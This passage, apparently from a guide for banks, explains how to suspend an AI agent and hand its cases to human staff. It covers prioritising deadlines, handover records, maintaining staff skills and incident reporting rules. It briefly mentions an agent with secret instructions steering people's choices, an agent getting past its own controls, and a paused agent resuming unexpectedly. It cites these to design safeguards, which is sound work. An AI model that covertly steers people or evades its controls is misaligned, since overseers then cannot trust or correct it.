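Some decisions need to be discarded even though all their facts are right. In Australia, a largely automated system stops income support for job seekers who do not complete required activities. A 2022 law gave officials more discretion over these decisions, but nobody updated the system, and for over two years it wrongly stopped payments, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examined whether the cancellations were lawful. An official who rechecked one might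 confirm that the person had missed an appointment, but the decision would still lack the judgement the law required. DEWR, the responsible department, says in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* that it plans to remove automated decision-making where the law requires it to.

Sound decisions also go out of date. The bank could release a loan approval an hour after the suspension, but after a week someone should check whether the applicant has borrowed elsewhere before releasing it.

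### What a clean sample shows

Suppose 600 of the 3,800 cases contain unissued decisions that the fault probably didn't affect. Rechecking a sample is quicker than rechecking all 600, but how staff choose the sample affects what they can conclude about the rest.

The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a guide for examiners at a US bank regulator, distinguishes judgmental from statistical samples. In a judgmental sample, examiners pick the items most likely to be wrong. In one of the guide's examples, they pick 24 of 100 problem loans and find five that the bank has misclassified. They may report those five, but they may not estimate that a fifth of the 100 are misclassified, because they chose the riskiest loans. An estimate for the whole group requires a random sample.

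Judgmental sampling is a good way to look for a suspected fault. If the bank finds none, it can take a random sample to estimate how many errors could remain. If 5% of the 600 decisions were wrong, a random sample of 60 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), so a clean sample is good evidence that the error rate is below 5%. But the queue could still contain wrong decisions for nearly 30 customers.

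Medical researchers use the same calculation, called the *rule of three*, for side effects that nobody has observed in a trial. If none of *n* people had the side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30, and also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. Superficial checking is a serious problem with AI decisions, because a reviewer who reads the agent's fluent explanation without opening the payslip will miss a misread income. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, the upper limit for a sample of 60 in which they found none doubles from 5% to 10%.

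The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for age and sex in drug trials. If only ten of the 60 applicants were self-employed, up to about 26% of the decisions on self-employed people could be wrong. The bank should sample each type of case separately if the fault might affect some types differently from others.

A single error in the sample of 60 raises the upper limit on the error rate to nearly 8%, but the error's cause matters more than the percentage. If it matches the suspected fault, staff should stop releasing similar decisions and recheck them all. A clean sample might justify releasing 600 small credit limit increases, since the bank can correct most mistakes later, but it is a weaker basis for sending 600 refusals.

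### Time left, harm and reversibility

The bank can handle the undecided cases in order of a working date, which is the legal deadline or the day serious harm to the customer would begin, whichever comes first. The legal deadline alone is not enough, because some customers will suffer serious harm well before it. When two cases have the same working date, the one whose harm is more severe and harder to reverse goes first.

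| Case on Tuesday | Legal deadline | When serious harm begins | Can money repair it? | Working date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan for a house purchase that completes tomorrow | In 12 working days | Tomorrow | No, if the sale falls through | Wednesday, first |
| Disputed $40 card payment | Tomorrow | None likely | Yes | Wednesday, second |
| Disputed $900 transfer that leaves a customer unable to pay rent | In 7 working days | Thursday | Only partly | Thursday |
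| Higher credit limit, with no purchase planned | In 3 working days | None likely | Yes | Friday |

Sorting by legal deadline alone would put the house purchase last. Staff should move a case forward only because of a harm they have recorded. Otherwise, the customers who phone most often will get answers first.

### Checking whether staff can meet the deadlines

Handling cases in order of deadline is called *earliest-deadline-first*. If any order would get every case finished on time, this one will. To check whether such an order exists, let *D*(*t*) be the number of cases due by the end of day *t*, and let *c* be the number the team finishes per day. Every case can be on time if, and only if, *D*(*t*) ≤ *c* × *t* for every deadline *t*. *Moore's Greedy Algorithm for Minimizing the Number of Late Jobs* (Menezes and Plaxton, 2026) proves this condition for a single worker.

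If more cases are due by Friday than the team can finish by then, some will be late in any order. If the team has time to finish all the cases due by each deadline, it will finish every case on time by handling those with the earliest deadlines first, because it does nothing due later until those cases are done. This treats the team as one worker, which is close enough for thirty people who each finish 12 similar cases a day, or 360 in total.

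Here is the check for the bank's 3,800 cases, treating them all as needing a full decision:

| By the end of working day | Cases due | Finished by 30 staff | Finished by 37 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 360 | 444 |
| 3 | 1,300 | 1,080 | 1,332 |
| 10 | 2,400 | 3,600 | 4,440 |

With 30 staff, the bank meets its deadlines on days 1 and 10 but is 220 cases short on day 3. A manager who looked only at the ten-day total would see spare capacity for 1,200 cases and miss the shortfall. The bank needs 37 staff to avoid late cases, since 36 would finish 1,296 by day 3 and leave four late.

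Even 37 leaves a margin of only 32 cases on day 3, which one person off sick for all three days would use up. The calculation also makes the standard assumption, described in *Elements of Scheduling* (Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020), that the time each job takes is known in advance. In a real queue, a clerk may expect a file to take 40 minutes and then find that half the documents are missing.

The check is also reliable only if every staff member can handle every case. Suppose 600 of the 1,300 urgent cases are disputes, and only 15 of the 37 staff can handle disputes. Those 15 will finish 540 by day 3, leaving 60 late, while the credit team has time to spare. The bank should run a separate check for each group of staff who cannot swap work.

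### Deciding which cases will be late

If the bank cannot find seven more people, it should first look for cases whose deadlines it can lawfully extend, such as electronic-transfer disputes that qualify for provisional credit. A person who handles 12 cases in an eight-hour day spends 40 minutes on each. If posting a credit takes five minutes, posting credits for 252 of these disputes would remove the shortfall.

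If too few cases qualify, the bank has to choose which ones will be late, and each will still be a breach. Menezes and Plaxton show that a simple method works when all cases take equally long. Staff rank the cases by how much harm a delay would do. Starting with the case where delay would do the most harm, they add each one to the on-time list if the list still passes the check. The remaining cases are late. This method makes as few cases late as possible and, among the methods that do so, avoids the most harm. For the bank, this usually means delaying the 220 of its 1,300 urgent cases where delay would do the least harm.

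When cases differ in length, minimizing the number of late cases can be unfair to people whose cases take longer. The Moore–Hodgson method produces the fewest late cases by adding them to a schedule in deadline order and dropping the longest one accepted so far whenever they can't all be finished on time. But a four-hour investigation into the theft of someone's savings takes as long as six ordinary cases, so the method would tend to drop it. A bank that judges its managers by the number of late cases encourages them to drop long cases too. It would be better to reserve time for the most harmful cases first and then use the method on the rest.

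Staff also have to decide when to handle cases that are already late. Suppose the 1,100 cases due from day 4 to day 10 are spread evenly, at about 157 a day. If the 30 staff start day 4 with the 220 late cases, they have time for only 140 of the 157 due that day, and 17 more become late. If they do the 157 first, the number of late cases stays at 220, but 17 of those customers wait until day 5. *Minimizing the Number of Tardy Jobs and Maximal Tardiness* (2024) proves that, in general, it is computationally hard to find the order that makes the fewest cases late and then keeps the worst delay as short as possible. A reasonable rule for an operations team is to do the day's due cases first, except where a late customer is suffering serious harm.

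### The backlog and the staff who used to do the work

Meeting the urgent deadlines does not clear the backlog, because customers keep sending new cases. If 300 arrive each day, keeping up with them takes 25 of the 30 staff. The other five reduce the backlog by 60 cases a day, so clearing 3,800 takes about 63 working days. Adding seven staff, for a total of 37, leaves 12 people to work on the backlog. They reduce it by 144 cases a day and clear it in about 26 working days.

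But if each of the 30 people finishes nine cases a day instead of 12, the team completes 270 and the backlog grows by 30 a day for as long as the agent is off.

A firm may no longer have enough people to do the agent's work by hand. In one case study in the Financial Stability Board's June draft, underwriters at a large international insurer received about 4,000 emailed requests a month for preliminary assessments, which salespeople use to choose an insurer for a client. Simple requests used to take one business day, and complex ones took two or three. AI now drafts each assessment in about 45 seconds, and the underwriters review it.

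The times are not directly comparable, because the AI produces only a draft in 45 seconds and the old figures probably included time in a queue. The case study mentions no job cuts, but the insurer now needs much less underwriting time for the same requests, so it would be natural to give the underwriters other work. If an assessment takes an hour by hand and ten minutes to review, the insurer's roughly 190 requests per working day would occupy 24 people by hand but only four as reviewers. If the AI stopped and only those four were available, they could complete 32 assessments a day, and the backlog would grow by about 158 a day. After a week, nearly 800 requests would be waiting from salespeople who are used to quick answers.

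The four reviewers look like enough staff on every ordinary day. A firm should therefore calculate its fallback capacity from the hours the job takes without AI, and decide which other work it would interrupt to free up staff.

### Fixed rules and simpler models

A simple scoring formula can take over part of the work. Suppose 200 of the bank's 300 new cases each day are credit applications, and the formula can safely approve half of them, leaving staff with 200 new cases a day. If the formula also approves half of the 2,600 applications already waiting, the 30 staff can clear the remaining 2,500 cases in about 16 working days instead of 63. This saves more time than hiring seven people, although the formula will approve some loans that a person would have refused.

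Fixed rules are quick and easy to check, but somebody has to keep them current. A rule that the bank last used two years ago may contain an outdated interest rate or omit a change in the law, as the Australian system did. A simpler statistical model can handle more varied cases, but it too becomes less accurate as customers and the economy change.

The bank can keep its fallback up to date by continuing to run it. In an example in the Financial Stability Board's draft, a retail lender adopts a machine-learning model and plans to keep its earlier non-AI model running alongside it to compare their results. The draft presents this as a way to monitor the new model, but it would also give the lender a working replacement if it suspends the new one.

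### Equal treatment before and during the suspension

Two applicants with the same finances may get different answers because one applied on Monday and the other on Wednesday. The agent might approve someone with little credit history based on regular wages and rent payments in their bank statements, whereas a traditional scoring formula would use only the short history. The Financial Stability Board's draft describes wider access to credit for such people as a benefit of using AI with alternative data. These applicants could lose that benefit during a suspension.

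The safest design lets the formula approve applications but not refuse them, and sends the rest to a person. If the formula approves half of all applicants but only a fifth of those under 25, younger people will still wait longer on average, even if staff eventually approve just as many of them. The bank can check for this beforehand by running a few hundred old applications through the formula, and can then assign more staff to the cases the formula does not approve.

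To keep decisions consistent, staff should apply the bank's written lending policy rather than try to match the agent's results. If the bank suspended the agent because it was refusing too many people, staff who aim for the same refusal rate will repeat the fault. They should also record whether the agent, the formula or a person decided each case. An applicant refused on Wednesday may well ask why a colleague on the same salary got a loan on Monday, and without that record the bank could not explain the difference.

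## Handing cases over to human staff

Once the bank has decided the order of its cases, it has to get each one to a person who can finish it. A clerk who gets only the agent's raw log could easily spend half of the 40 minutes available working out what has been done and what remains.

### The handover record

A *handover record* is the file a person receives in order to take over one case. It should fit on a page, with links to the evidence. Here is one for a hypothetical credit card dispute. At 10:00 on Tuesday 9 March 2027, the bank suspended the agent that was handling it.

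| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Refund $240 for a coffee machine that never arrived (customer's letter, received 12 February) |
| Facts and sources | Charge of $240 on 29 January (card ledger). No parcel arrived (customer's letter). Courier left the parcel with a neighbour on 2 February (merchant's email, 8 March). The last two may conflict, and nobody has asked the customer about the neighbour |
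| Done and confirmed | Asked the merchant for proof of delivery on 4 March (email log). The merchant replied on 8 March but attached no proof |
| Sent but unconfirmed | Acknowledgement letter, sent to the printing service on 9 March at 9:59. No reply |
| Promises to the customer | An update by noon on Wednesday 10 March (chat, 5 March) |
| Restrictions | Do not try to collect the $240 before the dispute is over |
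| Next legal deadline | Acknowledge in writing by Sunday 14 March, so post the letter by Friday. Resolve by 30 April |
| If the merchant sends no proof | Decide without it from 19 March |
| Agent's proposal, UNVERIFIED | Reject the claim because the merchant delivered the parcel |
| Owner | J. Ortiz, disputes team, accepted on 9 March at 11:20 |

The unconfirmed letter determines whether the bank has met its first deadline. Ortiz can post another, because a second acknowledgement does little harm, unlike a second payment. The promised update is due before either legal deadline. The agent's proposal is weaker than it looks, because the customer may not have agreed to have the parcel left with a neighbour, and the neighbour may still have it.

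*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar package for agents that pass a case to a person on their own initiative: the original request word for word, the failed attempts and the reason for the handover. The bank should add the reason for the suspension. If the bank halts an agent without warning, the agent cannot write this package in time, so the record has to be up to date already.

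### Combining logs with the agent's notes

Logs are usually accurate but omit a lot, while notes explain more but contain mistakes. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of combining the two. Thirteen people played a ten-minute game in which they ran errands for five hospital patients and then wrote a report for an imaginary successor. The researchers estimated how much searching each version of the report would save that successor. Reports that combined the players' notes with the game's logs saved a median of 549 units of effort, compared with 159 for the notes alone.

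The combined reports also contained more false information than reports based on the logs alone, mostly because players had misremembered names and places. Giving both sources directly to a language model made this much worse. The better method recorded where each fact came from and kept both versions when the sources disagreed, as the parcel entry does above.

Nobody took over a game using these reports, so the savings are estimates. The game's logs left out all conversations, which made the notes unusually valuable. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, which is far behind current models. Keeping the sources apart is still sensible for a bank, because the agent's notes may contain the fault that led to the suspension.

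Restrictions need their own field because they can weaken in a summary. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines this problem in notes that one AI model writes for another, which sees the note but not the full policy. If "do not share this file without approval" turns into "approval may be needed", the second model can treat it as a caveat and share the file. A clerk could look up the policy, but may not think to do so with many other cases to finish that day.

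### Evidence from hospital handovers

The best evidence for structured handovers comes from medicine. In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) studied a method called I-PASS in the children's wards of nine North American hospitals. The doctor going off shift says how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists the actions still to take, and explains what to do if something goes wrong. The doctor coming on shift then repeats the main points back.

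Medical errors fell by 23% across 10,740 admissions, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell by 30%. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which suggests the hospitals had not simply become safer in general. Handovers took no longer than before.

The study compared each hospital with itself, without a control group, and three of the nine showed no significant improvement. The hospitals also introduced training, feedback and posters at the same time, so the researchers could not tell which part helped.

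A bank should not expect the same 23%. Doctors hand over every day and can question the departing colleague, whereas a bank might hand over a thousand cases once a year from an agent that cannot answer. But the method's instruction for when something goes wrong, such as the merchant sending no proof, would transfer easily. So would the repeating back, which a clerk can do with a supervisor.

Spoken handovers in the study took about two and a half minutes per patient. At that rate, handing over 1,200 disputes would take the clerks 50 hours and the supervisors another 50, so the bank should reserve spoken handovers for cases where a misunderstanding could do serious harm. For the rest, the software could require the clerk to type the next step and its deadline before opening the case. Commercial products may lack even this check. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes tools from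 Microsoft, Intercom and Salesforce that pass the conversation or a summary to a human employee, but finds no evidence that they check whether the employee has understood it.

### Should staff see the agent's recommendation?

Showing staff the agent's proposal saves time and may alert them to something they would have missed, but it also encourages them to agree with the proposal. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a trial in which people whose AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. Some of them would presumably have chosen it anyway, and a working agent can probably influence people more than one line in a file can. Even so, it would be unwise to put the agent's proposal, such as "reject the claim", at the top of the page.

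A good compromise is to hide the agent's proposal until the clerk has recorded a provisional decision, and to send disagreements to a second person. Suppose the agent is wrong in 10% of 200 disputes, and clerks working alone are wrong in 8%. If their mistakes are independent and each dispute has only two possible outcomes, the clerk and the agent will disagree in about 33 cases. Reviewing those would take 22 hours at 40 minutes each. The clerk and the agent will both be wrong in only one or two cases, and nobody will notice those mistakes. The method works less well when the same thing, such as a forged delivery receipt, misleads both.

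Whether and when staff should see the agent's proposals also depends on why it was suspended. After a suspected intrusion, the bank should keep the proposals as evidence but leave them out of the handover record. If the supplier's service failed and the agent had been working well, staff could reasonably see its proposals from the start.

The Financial Stability Board's draft says people overseeing AI need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Incentive is the easiest to overlook. If the bank measures clerks by the number of cases they close, copying the agent's answer is the quickest way to do well. The draft suggests rewarding the quality of their decisions and investigating anyone who approves everything.

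### Making one person responsible

A case should change hands only when a named person accepts it. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a design for shared work between people and agents, uses this rule for shift changes. One person proposes the handover, and the software reassigns the work and records the exchange only after the other person accepts. A suspended agent cannot propose a handover, so a supervisor or the case software has to propose it. Until someone accepts, the case should belong to the shift manager.

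Before accepting, the person needs three things:

- **Authority to decide.** A loan officer with a $10,000 limit cannot approve a $15,000 car loan, and some decisions require a licence or a professional qualification, such as a physician's.
- **Access to the systems.** The agent may have used connections that have no screen for people, or an inbox that no employee can open. Thirty requests for new accounts at 10:05 could take the IT department until Thursday, so the bank should create the accounts in advance and test them.
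- **Time to do the work.** Otherwise the case has an owner on paper while nobody works on it.

Staff without authority to decide cases can still prepare them. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish drafts and pending records, which are easy to undo, from payments and final submissions, which are not. The distinction is about AI agents, but it also suits a short-staffed bank, where junior clerks can prepare refunds and letters as drafts and the few people with authority can release them.

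Each case needs exactly one owner, or the customer may get two refunds. A rule in a manual won't stop a paused agent that resumes unexpectedly, but software can enforce the rule by giving each case an ownership number. Suppose the number is 7 while the agent has the case. When a clerk accepts the case, the software changes the number to 8, and the payment system then rejects any request with the number 7. If two clerks try to accept the case at the same moment, only one can change the 7 to an 8, and the software rejects the other's attempt.

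Engineers call this number a *fencing token*. It protects only systems that check it. The bank's own payment software can check it, but a merchant's website cannot, so the bank also has to withdraw the agent's access to that website.

### When too many requests reach people at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights at major junctions, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The power cut affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

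Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day during a large power cut, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. The slow replies added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks when it was much smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

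Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's San Francisco outage looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to control how robotaxi companies use remote help.

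A bank could make the same mistake if it plans its support for an average day. For example, a team might be able to answer 300 questions an hour and normally get 100. If a fault raises demand to 600 an hour for two hours, 600 questions will be waiting at the end, and a new one will wait two hours for an answer. Even after demand falls back to 100 an hour, the team will need three more hours to catch up.

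Waymo paused its service, told the cars to park and brought them back to depots in waves. It later began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. A manager at a bank could similarly make one decision for a group of cases, such as giving provisional credit on all 90 transfer disputes due that week, so that clerks don't have to ask about each one.

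The order in which staff answer cases also matters. According to a post from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote staff might have had to free particular cars first. Bank cases can also block each other, for example when a couple's mortgage depends on a dispute over their deposit. But most bank cases can wait longer than a car in a junction, so a bank usually has more time to work out the order.

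### Do people lose the skill to take over?

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation leaves people with the hardest part of a job while taking away the practice they need to do it. Her examples came mainly from factories and power plants. An operator who only watches a machine gradually loses skill, but has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual. She also noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to learn what it was doing, which someone who takes over suddenly has no time to do.

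Bainbridge's paper makes an argument and reports no experiment, and its section on manual control of machinery has little to do with office work. The rest applies fairly well. A clerk who has not investigated a dispute for two years will have forgotten which documents to ask for. Bainbridge also worried that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never have learned the job. A bank that hires all its reviewers after introducing an agent will have the same problem.

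*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel, but used it only for some examinations. Among the 1,443 examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth or cancer fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4% in the three months after.

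The comparison was not randomised, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload could explain the fall. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

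A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, not a significant change. Less experienced doctors showed no significant change either, though some did very few examinations in the last phase.

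The two results may be compatible. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss may be temporary. If so, a bank should expect the most mistakes in the first days of a suspension, when staff also have the most urgent cases.

But both groups of doctors kept doing every examination themselves, with the AI as a second check. An agent that handles whole cases leaves staff with no practice, so they could lose more skill than either study measured. Even in medicine, the evidence is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

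### Keeping staff able to do the work

Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the plant by hand briefly in each shift or, if that was impractical, practise on a simulator. A bank has similar choices. The table compares three of them for 30 fallback staff at $40 an hour, assuming 250 working days a year and 40 minutes per case.

| Method | Practice for each person | Cost a year | Main weakness |
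|---|---|---|---|
| Regular manual casework: staff handle 15 of the 300 new cases each day | One case every two days | $100,000 | Too little practice with rare or difficult cases |
| Rotation: two people at a time work without the agent for a week | One week in every 15 | $160,000 | Skills and system access may lapse between turns |
| Reserve team: people with other jobs train on old cases one day a month | 12 days a year | $115,200 | Training finishes no real cases, and a suspension interrupts their other work |

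Regular manual casework is probably the best of these options for most banks, because it is the cheapest and quickly reveals expired passwords and changed forms. Banks should choose the cases at random, because staff who get only easy cases will not be ready for harder ones. They should also compare the staff's results with the agent's, since a growing gap could mean either the staff or the agent is getting worse.

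A reserve team is still useful for a large suspension, when the regular staff cannot cope alone. Old cases make good training material because the bank knows how they turned out and can include some in which the agent's proposal was wrong, but they cannot prepare people for new kinds of fault. For those, Bainbridge suggested teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. She also thought the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. A bank may be tempted to cut that investment if its agent has run for three years without a halt.

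## Notifying supervisors and customers

While staff take over the cases, someone else has to work out which authorities the bank must tell, how soon, and what its customers need to know. Under the main incident-reporting rules, the duty to report depends on what went wrong before the suspension and what the suspension disrupted. Suspending an AI agent does not in itself trigger any of these rules, so a bank might have to report one suspension of an agent but not another.

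### What makes a suspension reportable

A planned pause that disrupts nothing needs no incident report. Incident reporting under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers only events the firm did not plan. In Britain, the FCA's *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026) excludes controlled interruptions such as systems updates, as long as they go to plan. An update that overruns and leaves customers without a service can become reportable. Suspending the agent at 10:00 on the Tuesday because it is paying people twice does not count as planned in this sense, even though it is deliberate.

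If the halt disrupts a service, the effect on customers matters more than the cause. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021), usually called the 36-hour rule, includes failed upgrades and unrecoverable system failures as well as attacks among its examples. In one of the FCA's examples, a supplier's technical fault and the bank's failure to switch to another supplier count as a single incident. By the same reasoning, a faulty agent, its suspension and a fallback that fails to start would be one incident. If the fallback takes over within minutes, the firm may have nothing to report.

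The bank may have to report a security incident even if every service keeps running. An intruder who controlled the bank's agent might have read all 3,800 open disputes and credit applications. In addition to the banking rules, EU data protection law generally requires the bank to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach. An incident is harder to classify when the agent gets past its own controls without an attacker, because the access is unauthorised but nobody meant any harm.

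The banking rules are weakest on harm that the AI caused before the halt. For example, an agent that refused credit to people from one ethnic group for a month would not have interrupted any service or let anyone into the bank's systems. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act is meant to cover such cases. In Britain, a firm must also tell the FCA about anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told. If the event is not a reportable incident, the firm does this through its usual supervisory contact.

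### The tests and when each clock starts

The table gives the notification periods in the US 36-hour rule, the FCA's guidance, the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025), which supplements DORA. DORA and the UK rules also apply to insurers, but the US rule covers only banks and their service providers.

| Rule | What makes an event reportable | First notice | Later reports |
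|---|---|---|---|
| DORA (EU) | It affects critical services, and either involves malicious access that could cause data loss or passes two of six thresholds | Within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | Within 72 hours of the first notice, then a final report within a month |
| 36-hour rule (US) | It harms a computer system or its data, and materially disrupts the bank or is reasonably likely to | Within 36 hours of determining that this has happened | None |
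| UK rules, from 18 March 2027 | It disrupts a service or affects customers' data, and threatens intolerable harm to consumers, the soundness of firms, or markets | Within 24 hours of determining this; for payment providers, within 4 hours of first detecting the incident | After each significant change, then a final report within 30 working days of resolution |
| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | A high-risk AI system causes a serious incident | Within 15 days of becoming aware, 10 if someone has died, or 2 for the most widespread cases | A complete report, if the first was incomplete |

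DORA's six thresholds cover the customers and transactions affected, reputation, duration, geographical spread, data loss and cost. An incident passes a threshold if, for example, it affects more than a tenth of the customers who use the service, causes two hours' downtime in a system that supports a critical function, or costs more than €100,000. Banks get no extra time at weekends for the first two reports. A bank that cannot meet a deadline must tell the authority beforehand and explain why.

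The US rule requires much less. A bank need only tell its regulator that an incident has occurred, and a phone call or email is enough. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC expect the bank to take a reasonable time to work out how serious the incident is, and the 36-hour reporting period starts only once it has done so. If the agent's supplier provides services covered by US bank-service law, it must tell the bank as soon as possible about a material disruption that has lasted, or will probably last, at least four hours. The bank then decides for itself whether to report the incident.

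The FCA's *PS26/2* (2026) gives the start date for the UK rules. Banks will make one submission for all the UK financial regulators involved, although the regulators' tests differ in much the same way as their impact tolerances. The FCA expects firms to report an incident before it exceeds an impact tolerance. If a bank has a four-hour tolerance for outgoing payments and its payments have stopped for 90 minutes, it has used 37.5% of the tolerance, and it enters this figure on the full report form.

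The start date of Article 73 is less clear, but a bank probably has nothing to report under it before 2 December 2027. The article applies only to high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that define those systems and set their requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the rest of the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Article 73 was not postponed, so on a literal reading it is already in force. The European Commission had not published its final guidance on the article by late July 2026.

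Serious incidents under the AI Act include death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Providers must report these incidents, but those already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules have to report only the breaches of fundamental rights. A bank that builds its own credit agent and reports under DORA may qualify for this exception, and would then report mainly discrimination under Article 73.

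Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering a suspended agent in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Engineers who immediately retrain the agent to see whether the fault goes away could break this rule, which is another reason to work on a copy.

### The bank's timeline

Suppose the bank operates in the EU, the US and the UK, and all times are in the same time zone. It notices the duplicate payments and suspends the agent at 10:00 on Tuesday 9 March 2027. At 15:00 it concludes that the incident has affected more than a tenth of the day's payments and will cost more than €100,000, classifies it as major under DORA, and decides that it also meets the US test. The new UK rules start nine days later but keep the existing four-hour limit for payment providers.

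| Deadline | Notice | What the bank can honestly say |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 14:00 | UK payment incident report | The agent made three duplicate payments, and the bank stopped it at 10:00. Staff have been releasing payments since 11:30. The outcome of six payments is unknown, and so is the cause |
| Tuesday 19:00 | DORA initial notification | How and when the bank noticed the problem, which thresholds it passed, and that its continuity plan is in use. Four of the six payments arrived and two did not. The bank has not ruled out an attack |
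| Thursday 03:00 | US notice | An incident has occurred |
| Friday 19:00, if the first DORA notice went at 19:00 on Tuesday | DORA intermediate report | Which processes and customers the incident affected, what it has cost customers so far, and the temporary measures. Any cause is still a suspicion |
| Wednesday 17 March, if normal service returns that day | DORA updated report | When service returned, and whether people or the agent are providing it |
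| Monday 19 April, noon | DORA final report | The root cause, when the bank fixed it, and the costs and recoveries |

The UK deadline is four hours after detection, an hour before the bank finishes its DORA classification. A bank that waits for a single decision on severity before starting any forms will miss it. For an incident that did not affect payments, the new UK rules would allow until 15:00 on Wednesday. The final DORA report would be due a month after the update, on Saturday 17 April, but the weekend rule extends this to Monday. The bank should also call its US regulator on Tuesday afternoon instead of waiting until 03:00 on Thursday, since the rule requires notice as soon as possible.

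The Friday report is due even if nothing has changed. By then the bank may suspect a cause, perhaps that the agent treated late confirmations as failures and drafted new requests. It should present this as a theory, with the evidence so far, because it will have to correct the report if the cause turns out to be an intruder. The bank should also be careful with reassurances. "We have found no sign of an attack" is misleading if nobody has looked, and the bank cannot say that customer data are safe until someone has checked the logs.

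Supervisors do not expect a complete account on the first day. The European Commission limited the initial notification to the most significant information so that firms could concentrate on the incident. The FCA waits until a later phase to ask how many customers were affected, unless the bank has already resolved the incident.

The FCA treats an incident as resolved once the firm has the incident's effects under control and services are back to an acceptable level. Staff can achieve both while the agent is off, so the bank may file its final report weeks before deciding whether to restart it.

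Duffus and May recommend deciding in advance who reports an AI failure to the regulator, an area where many banks feel unprepared. It should not be the person running the halt, who will be busy. EU firms may eventually have fewer forms to file under a European Commission proposal, described by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), for a single entry point where one submission could count under several EU laws. Banks would still have to notify their US and UK regulators separately.

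### What to tell customers and counterparties

DORA requires a firm to inform its clients without undue delay if a major incident affects their financial interests, and to tell them what it has done to limit the harm. Notice is useful even where no law requires it, because customers who hear nothing may apply for the same loan again or resend a payment, which creates more work and possibly more duplicates.

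A useful notice tells customers what is delayed, what they should do and how to reach a person. It also has to be true for everyone who receives it. If the bank later releases decisions the agent made before 10:00, "We have not made a decision" may be false for those applicants. The bank can instead write "You do not have a decision from us yet", which is true for every recipient.

| Recipient | Suitable wording | Wording to avoid |
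|---|---|---|
| Credit applicant | "You do not have a decision from us yet. You do not need to apply again." | "We are unable to approve your application at this time." |
| Customer with a disputed payment | "We are still investigating. If you are short of money because of this payment, call us today." | "Your claim is on hold." |
| Supplier whose payment is unconfirmed | "We are checking whether this payment reached you. Please tell us if it has." | "Your payment is on its way." |
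| Merchant asked for evidence | "Please send proof of delivery to this address, which our staff are reading." | "No further action is needed." |
| Trading counterparty | "Trades we have already agreed still stand. This person will now confirm them." | "All activity is cancelled." |

The first phrase to avoid reads like a refusal, which in the US would need a proper refusal notice. "On hold" wrongly suggests that the legal deadline for the dispute has stopped. If the file is missing a document that only the customer can supply, the notice should include a request for it.

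The bank should take particular care when it asks suppliers to return duplicate payments, because fraudsters send similar messages. It can leave account details out of the message and ask the supplier to call the number in their contract. Notices generated from case files may also reveal that the bank is investigating the customer for money laundering, which the law generally forbids it to disclose.

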